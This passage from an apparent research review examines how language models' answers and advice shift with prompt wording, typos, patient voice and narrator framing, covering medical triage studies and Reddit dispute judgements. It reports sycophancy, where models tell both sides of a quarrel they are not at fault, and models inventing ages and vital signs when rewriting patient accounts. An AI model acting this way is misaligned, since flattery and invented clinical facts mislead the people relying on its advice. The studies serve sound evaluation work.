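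Some of that share may be noise, since any random change in an answer widens the gap on an individual question. The same doubt applies to most of this work. Hua and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues used settings that should make a model give the same answer to the same prompt, but these settings don't rule out noise, and neither group measured how much answers varied when the wording stayed the same.

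*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when researchers sent the identical request ten times, and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. Random variation between identical requests therefore explains little of the instability, although scoring a robot is very different from giving advice.

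### Typos, stray characters and missing words

People also make mistakes when they type, and these seem to do more harm than careful paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues tested several kinds of small edit in Brittlebench. For each kind, they took the version that lowered a model's score the most and averaged the drop over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and other word-level edits | Characters added around the prompt | Paraphrases |
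|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores very little, though GPT-5 was a clear exception. The largest drop came from adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points. The models had to answer with a letter, so some of that drop may come from the kind of formatting problem Hua and colleagues describe. Choosing the most damaging edit in each group also exaggerates the drops somewhat.

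Romanou and colleagues also report that wording accounts for roughly half of the variation in most open models' results, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are easy to misread. They divide the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variation = differences between questions + differences between versions of the same question

In an invented example, a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in every version and the other ten correctly in half of the versions. Its accuracy is 95%. If each answer is scored 0 or 1, the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The ten unstable questions contribute 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 of this. Wording therefore accounts for 53% of the variance, even though it affects only a tenth of the questions.

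A weaker model might have the same ten unstable questions but get 40 of the others wrong every time. The total would rise to 0.2475 and the share due to wording would fall to 10%, although the model is just as unstable. The share can therefore show which of two models is more stable only if their accuracy is similar. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so their shares include run-to-run noise and are upper bounds on the share due to wording.

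Results on health tasks are mixed. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model, on three tasks: judging the emotion in tweets, classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about patients' notes. The study altered the text by adding typos, replacing words with others that sound alike, and deleting words.

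Joshi describes the models as notably robust because the score improved or fell by less than 5% in 56% of 270 comparisons. It fell further in the other 44%, including 15 comparisons where it fell by more than half. Deleting words hurt scores the most. In a summary of 72 comparisons, scores fell little or not at all in two thirds of those with typos or sound-alike words, but in only a third of those with deletions.

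A lower score after deletions is not necessarily a fault, because deleting words can remove facts, and the answer may then need to change. Joshi removed up to half of the words, and in one example "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, became just "scleral". Higher scores are also open to question. One abstract was about gallbladder cancer, but the dataset's official label for it was "digestive system disease". The model first classified it as a tumour, which was marked wrong. When Joshi altered key words such as "carcinoma", the model switched to the official label and its score went up, even though it no longer identified the cancer.

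### Do the newest models still do this?

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, come closest to a re-test on current models. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related problems that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and gave each problem to 18 models six times. From these runs they estimated how often a model would get all four problems in a group right on four tries each, or 16 answers in a row:

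| Model | Single tries correct | Groups with all 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across problems, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It gets all 16 right much more often than that because its errors cluster on a few problems that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, consistent failures caused about half of the shortfall, and changes between identical runs caused the rest.

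The variants rename objects, reorder clauses or alter the picture, and the correct answer can change as a result, so they are not strict paraphrases. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that it was harder than the others. Kelly and colleagues also kept only problems that at least one earlier model had failed, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often advice would change, but the results do show that even the best current models can succeed on one version of an easy problem and fail on another.

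### What is missing for advice?

Many of these benchmarks reword the request but not the description of the problem. Hua and colleagues' templates, for example, keep the science question the same word for word. For the man with chest tightness, this would mean replacing "What should I do?" with "Please advise me on the next step" and leaving his account of the stairs, the sweating and his father unchanged. A model could pass that test and still miss the episode at rest when he mentions it in passing while describing his worries about work.

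Even when researchers reword the problem itself, they usually make small changes. A factual question is often one sentence long, with no story. The worried man's message is more than three times as long as the nurse's summary and puts the facts in a different order. Studies that retell a patient's whole account are closer to this example.

Zhang and colleagues' count of changed answers is easier to adapt to advice than an accuracy score. An accuracy score requires an answer key, which may not exist for a problem such as a quarrel between sisters, and it treats all wrong answers alike.

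It is hard to predict whether advice will be more or less stable than these answers. A longer retelling gives a model more chances to go wrong, but a four-level scale allows more variation than a question about an obscure date, because many different replies fall on the same level. Difficulty probably matters too. In the human-marked sample, Gemma 2 gave the same result under all 12 templates on 86% of the school science questions, compared with 52% of the graduate-level ones. An advice test of textbook emergencies could therefore miss most of the instability, so it should include cases close to the line between two levels.

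## Does medical advice change with the patient's voice?

An AI model can give patients different medical advice because of how they sound, even when they report the same facts. Several studies have found this, mostly with models that are now old. The studies disagree on whether patients end up with less care or more.

### Typos, tone and gender

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways. Simple scripts made five of the changes: typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all capitals and all lower case. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, made the other four. It swapped the patient's gender, removed mentions of gender, made the message sound uncertain, or made it more "colorful", meaning dramatic or slangy. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med then replied to the messages. Llama 3 8B also classified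 each reply by whether it advised managing at home, visiting a clinician, or getting a test or other resource.

In the best-known result, models changed their advice about whether patients should manage at home 7 to 9 percentage points more often when the messages were altered than when the researchers sampled fresh replies to the original messages. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described this as "a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions", but the paper's figure counts changes in both directions, including patients whom a model first told to manage at home and then told to seek care.

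The table gives the results for six of the nine changes, in points above the noise floor:

| Change to the message | All changes in self-care advice | Changes towards self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The paper's averages across all nine are 7.3 points for changes of any kind and 4.6 points for changes towards self-care, so the models advised self-care for more patients, but by about 5 points rather than 7 to 9. Wrong changes towards self-care, judged against clinicians' replies, rose by 4.1 points.

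The scripted edits give the clearest evidence, because capital letters and extra spaces cannot change the symptoms described. Colourful language had the largest effect, but a small model rewrote those messages and may have changed more than the tone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which uses the same kinds of gender and tone change, prints its instructions to the rewriting model. The gender instructions end with "making no other changes", but those for uncertain and colourful language set no such limit, so a model following them could easily make a pain sound worse.

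Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about as often as adding typos did, which suggests that much of the effect came from a general sensitivity to changes in the text. The researchers also report gaps between men and women, such as about 7% more errors for women when extra spaces were added. But the men and women in the dataset had written about different problems, and choosing between home care and a visit may be harder for some problems than for others.

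To control for noise, the researchers subtracted only the noise floor of the original messages, which can distort the size of a shift.

In their 2026 follow-up, Gourabathina and colleagues found that the models tended in the other direction, recommending unnecessary care more often than physicians did. Rewriting the messages often made this worse. The follow-up used different models and had GPT-4o write the altered messages, so it is hard to say why the direction changed. Together, the studies are good evidence that tone can change a model's advice, but not that a dramatic message reliably gets a patient less care.

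### One case in three voices

*Same Illness, Different Voice* retold whole cases instead of adding a few dramatic phrases. It presented 1,000 cases from US medical licensing questions in three voices. One was clinical. The other two were "marked", meaning recognisably personal or social: a "socioeconomic" voice full of worries about money and work, and a "cultural" voice that drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered each question by choosing from a list.

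Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the socioeconomic one and 53.1% for the cultural one. Accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower on average for the two marked voices (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), which meant about a quarter more wrong answers. Every model did worse with each marked voice than with the clinical one. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their gaps between voices were no smaller. The study tested only 12 models, none large by current standards, so it could have missed a modest benefit from size.

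Agreement between the answers to the clinical and marked versions, measured by kappa, averaged 0.57. If a model uses four answer options about equally often, a kappa of 0.57 means it gives the same answer to both versions roughly two thirds of the time. The diagnosis or treatment therefore changed far more often than one would expect from the drop in accuracy.

One case is about a 53-year-old shopkeeper with dementia. For eight months he has been irritable and rude to customers, and he has accused one of using black magic on his shop. He gets confused with money and cannot recall the names of things, but he has no hallucinations. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, which tends to affect behaviour and language early.

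With the clinical version, eight of the 11 models in this comparison chose Pick's disease and three chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations. With either marked version, two chose Pick's disease and eight chose Lewy body dementia. Since both versions produced the same shift, the "phantoms or spirits" in the cultural version are probably not the main reason for it.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the clinical version. It describes the man's rudeness as "social disinhibition", his confusion over money as "executive dysfunction" and his trouble finding words as "progressive anomia". These are textbook terms for symptoms of frontotemporal dementia, so they give the model part of the diagnosis. The original exam question describes the man much more plainly, for example as sometimes behaving very rudely to customers.

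The models answered only the retellings, not the original questions, so some of the 9.6-point gap may come from clinical terms making a case easier rather than patients' voices making it harder. That would not help a real patient, who still has to describe the problem without those terms. But it would mean the likely cause is trouble translating everyday descriptions into medical ones, rather than a reaction to the patient's social background.

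### Can anything else explain the gap?

The marked versions were longer than the clinical ones, often left out the exact age, and usually added details. The researchers checked these explanations by repeating the comparison on subsets of the cases:

| Cases included | Number | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| Both marked versions give the age as a number | 299 | 8.5 |
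| The same, with at most one clinically relevant addition in each | 106 | 6.5 |
| Socioeconomic version also contains the whole original question | 84 | 6.8 |

The last row, the superset test, compares only the clinical and socioeconomic versions, which were 8.9 points apart overall. In this test they were 6.8 points apart. Missing facts cannot explain that gap, but the clinical version's terminology or the distraction of a long story could. The confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 10.6 points, so the test shows that a gap remains but not whether it is smaller than the overall gap.

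The length of the retelling made little difference to the gap, which was 9.4 points for the shorter half and 9.8 for the longer half. The number of clinically relevant additions did not predict the gap either. This was true for the counts from each of three judge models, but no clinician checked those counts.

Two confounds remain. The marked versions were generated at a higher temperature, which may have made their phrasing odd, and they were narrated in the first person. Either difference could account for some or all of the 9.6 points. The researchers accept this and claim only that models are sensitive to "these marked retellings".

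The voices may also not sound like real patients. In the cultural version, the shopkeeper says that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket". Three physicians gave the cultural voice an average realism score of 4.19 out of 5, against 4.89 for the clinical voice, but they agreed poorly with one another. Nobody from the communities portrayed checked the language. The results are better evidence about how models handle elaborate, indirect accounts than about how they treat any particular group.

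### Rewriting the account first

The same study tried several ways of closing the gap. One was an instruction to ignore how patients describe their symptoms and focus on the clinical facts. Another asked each model to rewrite the patient's account as a short clinical vignette, then answer from the rewrite alone. A third had the model fill in a fixed schema, a form with fields such as age, symptoms and medications, and answer from that. These are the averages for the 11 models that could follow the instructions:

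| Method | Clinical voice | Marked voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| The same, plus step-by-step reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a vignette | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Fixed schema | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Schema plus a reasoning step and medical tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |

The schema with tools has the best result in the last column, even though it gives the worst answers for every voice. This is levelling down, in which the gap closes because the better-served telling gets worse. The simple instruction to ignore the voice also levelled down slightly, lowering the clinical voice's score by 1.3 points without improving the scores of the marked voices.

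Rewriting halved the gap, and about three quarters of that improvement came from better answers to the marked voices. The schema kept 72 to 73% of the facts in the marked accounts, as scored by a judge model, while the rewrites kept 81 to 84%. The schema's form had no field for home remedies or exposures, so a more complete form might do better.

The rewrites were seriously flawed because the models invented details to make them look like proper vignettes. In 34% of the rewrites of marked accounts, they stated an exact age that the patient had not given, typically off by eight years. They added a vital sign, test result or dose that wasn't in the account to 29% of the socioeconomic rewrites and 19% of the cultural ones. For the man with chest tightness, a rewrite might add a normal blood pressure that nobody had measured, which a model could then treat as a reassuring sign. Some invented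 values matched the original exam question, which suggests that models occasionally reproduced the case from their training data.

Part of the benefit may also have come from the test's design. After rewriting, the model received the exam's original question sentence, such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?", but when it answered directly, it received the patient's version of that sentence. In the 207 cases where both marked accounts already contained the original sentence, rewriting still narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the other cases.

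Rewriting also depends on the model's ability to follow instructions. The medical model OpenBioLLM-8B usually failed to answer in the required format, and its accuracy fell by 37.9 points. Developers who use this method should keep the patient's own words alongside the rewrite and check every number in the rewrite against them.

### When a relative plays the symptoms down

A patient's account can also include other people's opinions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases in 16 versions each, for 960 replies in total. The versions combined four features: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as insurance or transport made it hard to get care. Everything else followed a fixed template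 with headings such as "Symptoms" and "History", so the test changed what the message included but not the patient's voice.

Only the relative's or friend's reassurance had a statistically significant effect, and only in borderline cases. The advice differed from the reference answer in 8 of 240 replies without the reassurance and 32 of 240 with it. The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. This does not mean that the advice was 11.7 times as likely to change. The rate rose fourfold, and the simple odds ratio is about 4.5:

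odds ratio = (32 / 208) / (8 / 232) = 4.5

The larger figure comes from a statistical model that allows some cases to be much more changeable than others, so it measures the effect within a single case.

The odds ratio also doesn't measure the direction of the changes. heise online's *ChatGPT Health*, a German news report, presents 11.7 as the increase in the odds of a less urgent assessment, but only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Since 32 changes followed reassuring remarks, at least 11 of those were towards more urgent care. A relative's opinion might be weak evidence that a problem is mild, which could justify some of the downward changes, but it is hard to see how it could justify the upward ones. All but two of the 32 changes stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable.

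In clear-cut cases that needed prompt care, the tool underestimated the urgency in 17.9% of replies without the reassurance and 13.4% with it. That difference could be due to chance, and these results give no sign that a dismissive relative makes the tool miss serious illness. The researchers suggest that such a remark may influence the answer more in borderline cases.

Race and gender had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. In the clear-cut cases, the tool underestimated urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data are compatible with anything from an 8-point disadvantage for white patients to a 14-point disadvantage for Black patients. In one version of the diabetic ketoacidosis case, the tool underestimated urgency for four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. A split at least that uneven would occur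 by chance more than a quarter of the time.

Adding normal test results had a larger effect on one safety feature, ChatGPT Health's banner linking to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message gave only his symptoms and history, and in none when it also included normal test results. The urgency level was the same throughout, so an evaluation that recorded only urgency would have missed the change. For another patient, the banner appeared in all 16 replies with test results and in 7 of 16 without them. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so this is a clear failure of invariance.

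### What happens when models can answer freely?

The test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In the study's published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that real patients do not write such prompts and recommended open-ended answers. The researchers replied that a standard format let them isolate the effect of each feature, and acknowledged that they had not tried other wordings of the prompt. The same reviewer later pointed out that the count of 960 replies makes the test seem more varied than it was, since most of the versions hardly changed the result.

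According to *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies*, a blog post by the clinical AI vendor iatroX, OpenAI similarly objected that the study did not reflect typical use and that the tool is meant for conversations with several turns.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of that objection. They gave the same 60 cases, without the reassuring remarks or barriers to care, to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had a language model rewrite each case as a patient might put it, instructed not to add or remove facts. A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the researchers replaced the eight that had changed the urgency or content.

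The models answered both wordings in two ways, with a letter and in free text. Two judge models placed the free-text replies on the same four-level scale. The last column covers the four emergency cases behind the original study's best-known result, that ChatGPT Health underestimated 51.6% of emergencies:

| Wording and answer format | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated less urgent |
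|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

When the models answered with a letter, they did slightly better with the patient's wording than with the original. Of 720 replies, 32 changed from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong. By contrast, *Same Illness, Different Voice* found a 9.6-point loss. The difference could be because the models here were newer and probably much larger, because the rewrites were plain and contained no money worries or elaborate metaphors, or because a physician had removed the rewrites that changed the case. The original prompt also required an explanation and a confidence score, so the wording was not the only thing that changed.

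When the models answered freely, they scored worst on the patient's wording, but the 50% figure for emergencies is misleading. The judges placed every reply that counted as too low under "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", one level below emergency care. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the judges had to choose between emergency care and a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours.

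About 60% of all the free-text replies advised more urgent care if something the model did not know turned out to be true, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that stops after one reply cannot show what the model would have advised once the patient answered. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider the most important missing experiment to be one that gives the model scripted answers to its questions.

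Models can also do better in free text. In a separate test with newly written cases, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in 4 of 25 replies when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded from this test that the answer format caused the failures. After the larger test, the researchers withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores a model's performance.

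### How far do the findings carry over to current models?

The three main studies all found changes in advice that the facts did not seem to justify, but each only partly isolates the cause. Only *The Medium is the Message* measured noise by repeating the original messages. The ChatGPT Health test sent each version once, although the small share of replies that changed without any reassuring remark gives a rough idea of the noise. None of the studies included a neutral paraphrase that matched the altered message in length and amount of rewording. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that models are unstable than that any particular feature of a patient's voice is responsible.

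Some evidence suggests that newer models can still react to a relative's reassurance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases with symptoms only. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the ketoacidosis case, and its advice varied most when someone had played down the symptoms. The original study found no such effect in clear-cut cases, so models may differ, but two cases are too few to be sure.

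Other recent tests measure whether the advice is right but do not vary how the patient sounds. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* asked three models about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4.7% of 150 replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk questions, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. Even the best model makes enough mistakes that the patient's voice could affect which patients get wrong advice.

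A model's stated confidence is little help in spotting those mistakes. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when its advice was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

The newest models in these tests of wording and voice are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. A re-test would be fairly easy because all 3,000 retellings from *Same Illness, Different Voice* are public. Also testing the original exam questions and a neutral first-person version of each case would show whether current models still lose accuracy and whether the patient's voice is the reason.

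## Does advice on personal and legal disputes change with the narrator?

A user asking for advice about a quarrel is one of the people in it, and often there is no agreed answer to compare the advice with. Models often change their verdict when the quarrel is described differently or the answer format changes, although design problems make some of the published effects look larger or smaller than they are. For legal questions, the evidence mostly shows how often models give different answers when the same hard question is repeated.

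### What a flip means without a right answer

Suppose a woman stays away from her sister's birthday dinner because the sister has owed her £300 since the spring. The assistant advises her to apologise when the story is told one way, and to ask for the money first when it is told another way. Both replies may be reasonable, so the change in advice does not prove that the assistant made a mistake. By contrast, if the assistant gave the man with chest tightness two different levels of urgency, at least one would be wrong.

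Inconsistent advice matters even when a dispute has no accepted answer, because what the narrator does next then depends on how she worded the problem. People who know which details win sympathy could get more support than people who don't. Without an accepted answer, a tester cannot measure accuracy, so consistency is often the main thing left to check.

The facts of a quarrel are also harder to separate from the way someone tells it. "I felt awful afterwards" belongs on the fact sheet because regret affects what a person should do after a quarrel. "She always does this" belongs there too, because it is evidence of a pattern as well as a complaint. An assistant may also reasonably reply that either course is sensible, and it is consistent if it gives that reply to every telling.

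### Nearly 3,000 quarrels from Reddit

To test this on real disputes, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who is at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post:

- Three had surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
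- Two counted as changes of viewpoint. One retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang.
- Six had persuasive remarks, three against the narrator ("Most people I talked to say I overreacted") and three in the narrator's favour ("I don't think I did anything wrong here").

Four models chose from five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is not enough information. They made 129,156 judgements of the altered posts. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the one that model gave most often in three runs on the original post.

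| Model | Surface edits | Changes of viewpoint | Persuasive remarks | Published noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed most often. The paper's text gives flip rates of 54.0% for "no one at fault", 50.6% for "everyone", 29.8% for "narrator" and 8.9% for "other party". These rates cannot all be right. The original verdicts blamed the other party in 55.6% of cases, so the overall flip rate would be about 18% even if all the rest had flipped at only 29.8%. The paper gives an overall rate of 12.4%, which matches its table of flip rates.

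The abstract and the text also give different correlations between a model's inconsistency on the original post and its flips. They range from 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract and from 0.23 to 0.49 in the text. Both sets of figures show that flips are more common on posts where the model's answers were already inconsistent, but the strength of this relationship is unclear.

### Why the noise floor is too high

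Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that the effect of surface edits was mostly noise, because the flip rate of 7.5% is below the noise floor of 8.3%. However, the two percentages measure different things. A flip means that one new run differed from the most common verdict of three, while the noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, and three runs have more chances to disagree.

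Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a post with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same alternative. With no change to the post at all, the chances are:

- three runs are not unanimous: 3p(1 − p)
- a new run differs from the majority of three: p(1 − p) × (1 + 4p(1 − p))

If p is 95%, the chance that three runs disagree is 14.3% and the chance of a flip is 5.7%. The chance of a flip is always between a third and two thirds of the chance that three runs disagree, so the comparable noise floor for all four models is roughly 3 to 5.5%. Surface edits therefore changed about 2 to 5 percentage points more verdicts than repetition alone would have, which is a small but probably real effect.

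Some of these edits may have changed the substance of the posts. One edit to a post about body image removed the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that every one kept the central conflict. But one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and they agreed no better than chance on which posts these were.

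### Viewpoint or labels?

The 24.3% flip rate for changes of viewpoint is well above what noise could plausibly explain, but viewpoint may not be the main cause. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version changed the wording but not the narrator's viewpoint. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Even so, 21.3% of verdicts flipped in this version.

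The models also received different instructions and labels for these versions. They had to decide whether the narrator was "the asshole" in the original posts and "at fault" in the first-person version. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault without being an asshole, so a model could reasonably answer the two questions differently.

The third-person version had a flip rate of 27.3%, six percentage points higher than the first-person version. That gap is a better rough estimate of the effect of viewpoint than either rate alone, although the instructions for the two versions also differed slightly. Judging the original posts with the new labels would have shown how many flips came from the labels alone.

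### Remarks that backfire

One narrator tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally found no one at fault, and the other blamed the girlfriend. When the rewriting model replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

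Across all the posts, self-justifying remarks raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 points. The table of blame shifts groups these remarks with the two other kinds meant to help the narrator, which cited supportive friends or the other person's past behaviour. Together, the three kinds moved 1,404 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 938 away, a net shift of about 1.3 points. Subtracting the listed groups from the total shows that surface edits moved 239 verdicts towards blame and 490 away. Because surface edits had the opposite net effect, the backfiring isn't just a general effect of small edits.

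The model that wrote the self-justifying versions was also told to remove statements that contradicted the new remark, and in one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". A narrator who no longer expresses regret may deserve a harsher verdict, so part of the shift could be a sensible response to a changed fact.

Remarks against the narrator can also be relevant. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", for example, is evidence of a pattern, and a good judge should take it into account. The largest shift, 4.3 points towards blaming the narrator, came from saying that other people disapproved. Without human verdicts on the same altered posts, nobody can say whether the models gave such remarks too much or too little weight.

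### What happens when the answer format changes?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested 100 unaltered posts while changing how they prompted the models. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, which developers use to set up a model before the user's message arrives, changed 22.5%, ranging from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1. Sending only the post, with no instructions or labels, changed 55%.

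These percentages are not directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits. The researchers chose the 100 posts so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts were split evenly between four kinds of blame. Verdicts against the other party are the most stable, and they made up a quarter of GPT-4.1's verdicts in this sample but more than half of all verdicts in the main study. Format may still matter more than wording, but this comparison exaggerates the difference.

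Without labels, the share of replies that put the narrator at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Another 21% gave no verdict, and many of these offered sympathy and practical suggestions instead. A person who simply describes a quarrel to an assistant is therefore much less likely to hear that they are to blame than the forced-choice results suggest.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain because GPT-4.1 mini sorted each free-form reply into one of the five verdicts. In the table of label agreement, two people gave the same label to 67.8% of 59 replies (kappa 0.59), while the model matched one of them on 47.5% and the other on 55.9%. The model labelled 40% of the replies as having no verdict, compared with 15 to 19% for the people, so some of the 55% must be labelling error.

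Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. On that measure, in a larger sample that included altered posts, 775 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them when answers were free-form, and 100 changed the other way. The direction of the change is therefore well supported.

Assigning blame is different from giving advice, however. An assistant can sympathise with the woman who missed the dinner and still tell her to apologise. A test of advice would need to record whether the assistant told her to apologise, ask for the money or wait in each reply. Those recommendations might change less with the narrator than the verdicts on blame do.

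Longer reasoning made the verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three labelled formats 69.2% of the time with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. The figure was 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and 58.6% for V3.

### Both sides of the same dispute

A tester can present a dispute from each side to avoid having to decide who is right. If the woman is right to stay away from the dinner, her sister can't also be blameless. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 1,591 forum posts in which most readers had judged the narrator not to be in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's side, and 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged both versions. On average, the models told both narrators they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes.

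As in the shortest-path test, the tester can spot a mistake without knowing the right answer. But the test depends on two assumptions, one of which is that somebody must be at fault. The models could answer only that the narrator was or was not in the wrong, so a model that thought neither person had done anything wrong would have to clear both. Some of the 48% may therefore be reasonable.

The other assumption is that both stories contain the same facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a small student project by Wang, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the rate of clearing both sides by 13 points. The rate remained high, but poor rewriting evidently accounted for part of the original result.

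Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test in spring 2026 with 1,000 pairs and newer models. They compared the consumer apps with the APIs, the connections that developers and most researchers use. This table shows how often each model cleared both sides:

| Model | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
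| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Random variation does not explain these gaps. When the researchers submitted each pair to the apps three times, the result was the same every time for 91.4% of pairs. Apps add their own instructions and other features, but the researchers could not identify which of these made the difference. Three of the four models did much better through the API than the 48% average in the earlier test, but someone using ChatGPT's app would have seen little of that improvement. Newer models have since been released, and the rewritten stories came from the same collection that Wang criticised.

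Advice needs a different two-sided test, because good advice to one person need not be the opposite of good advice to the other. An assistant could sensibly tell one sister to apologise for missing the dinner and the other to repay the £300. It would fail if it told each sister to wait for the other to apologise, because following that advice would prolong the quarrel.

Models do not always favour the narrator. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate 131 disputes on which human judges had been evenly divided. On a scale from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are), GPT-4o averaged 2.86, slightly towards blaming the narrator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick leaned the same way. These results may differ from Cheng and colleagues' because of the disputes chosen or the format, since a five-point scale lets a model blame someone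 slightly without condemning them.

### "I" or "a student says"

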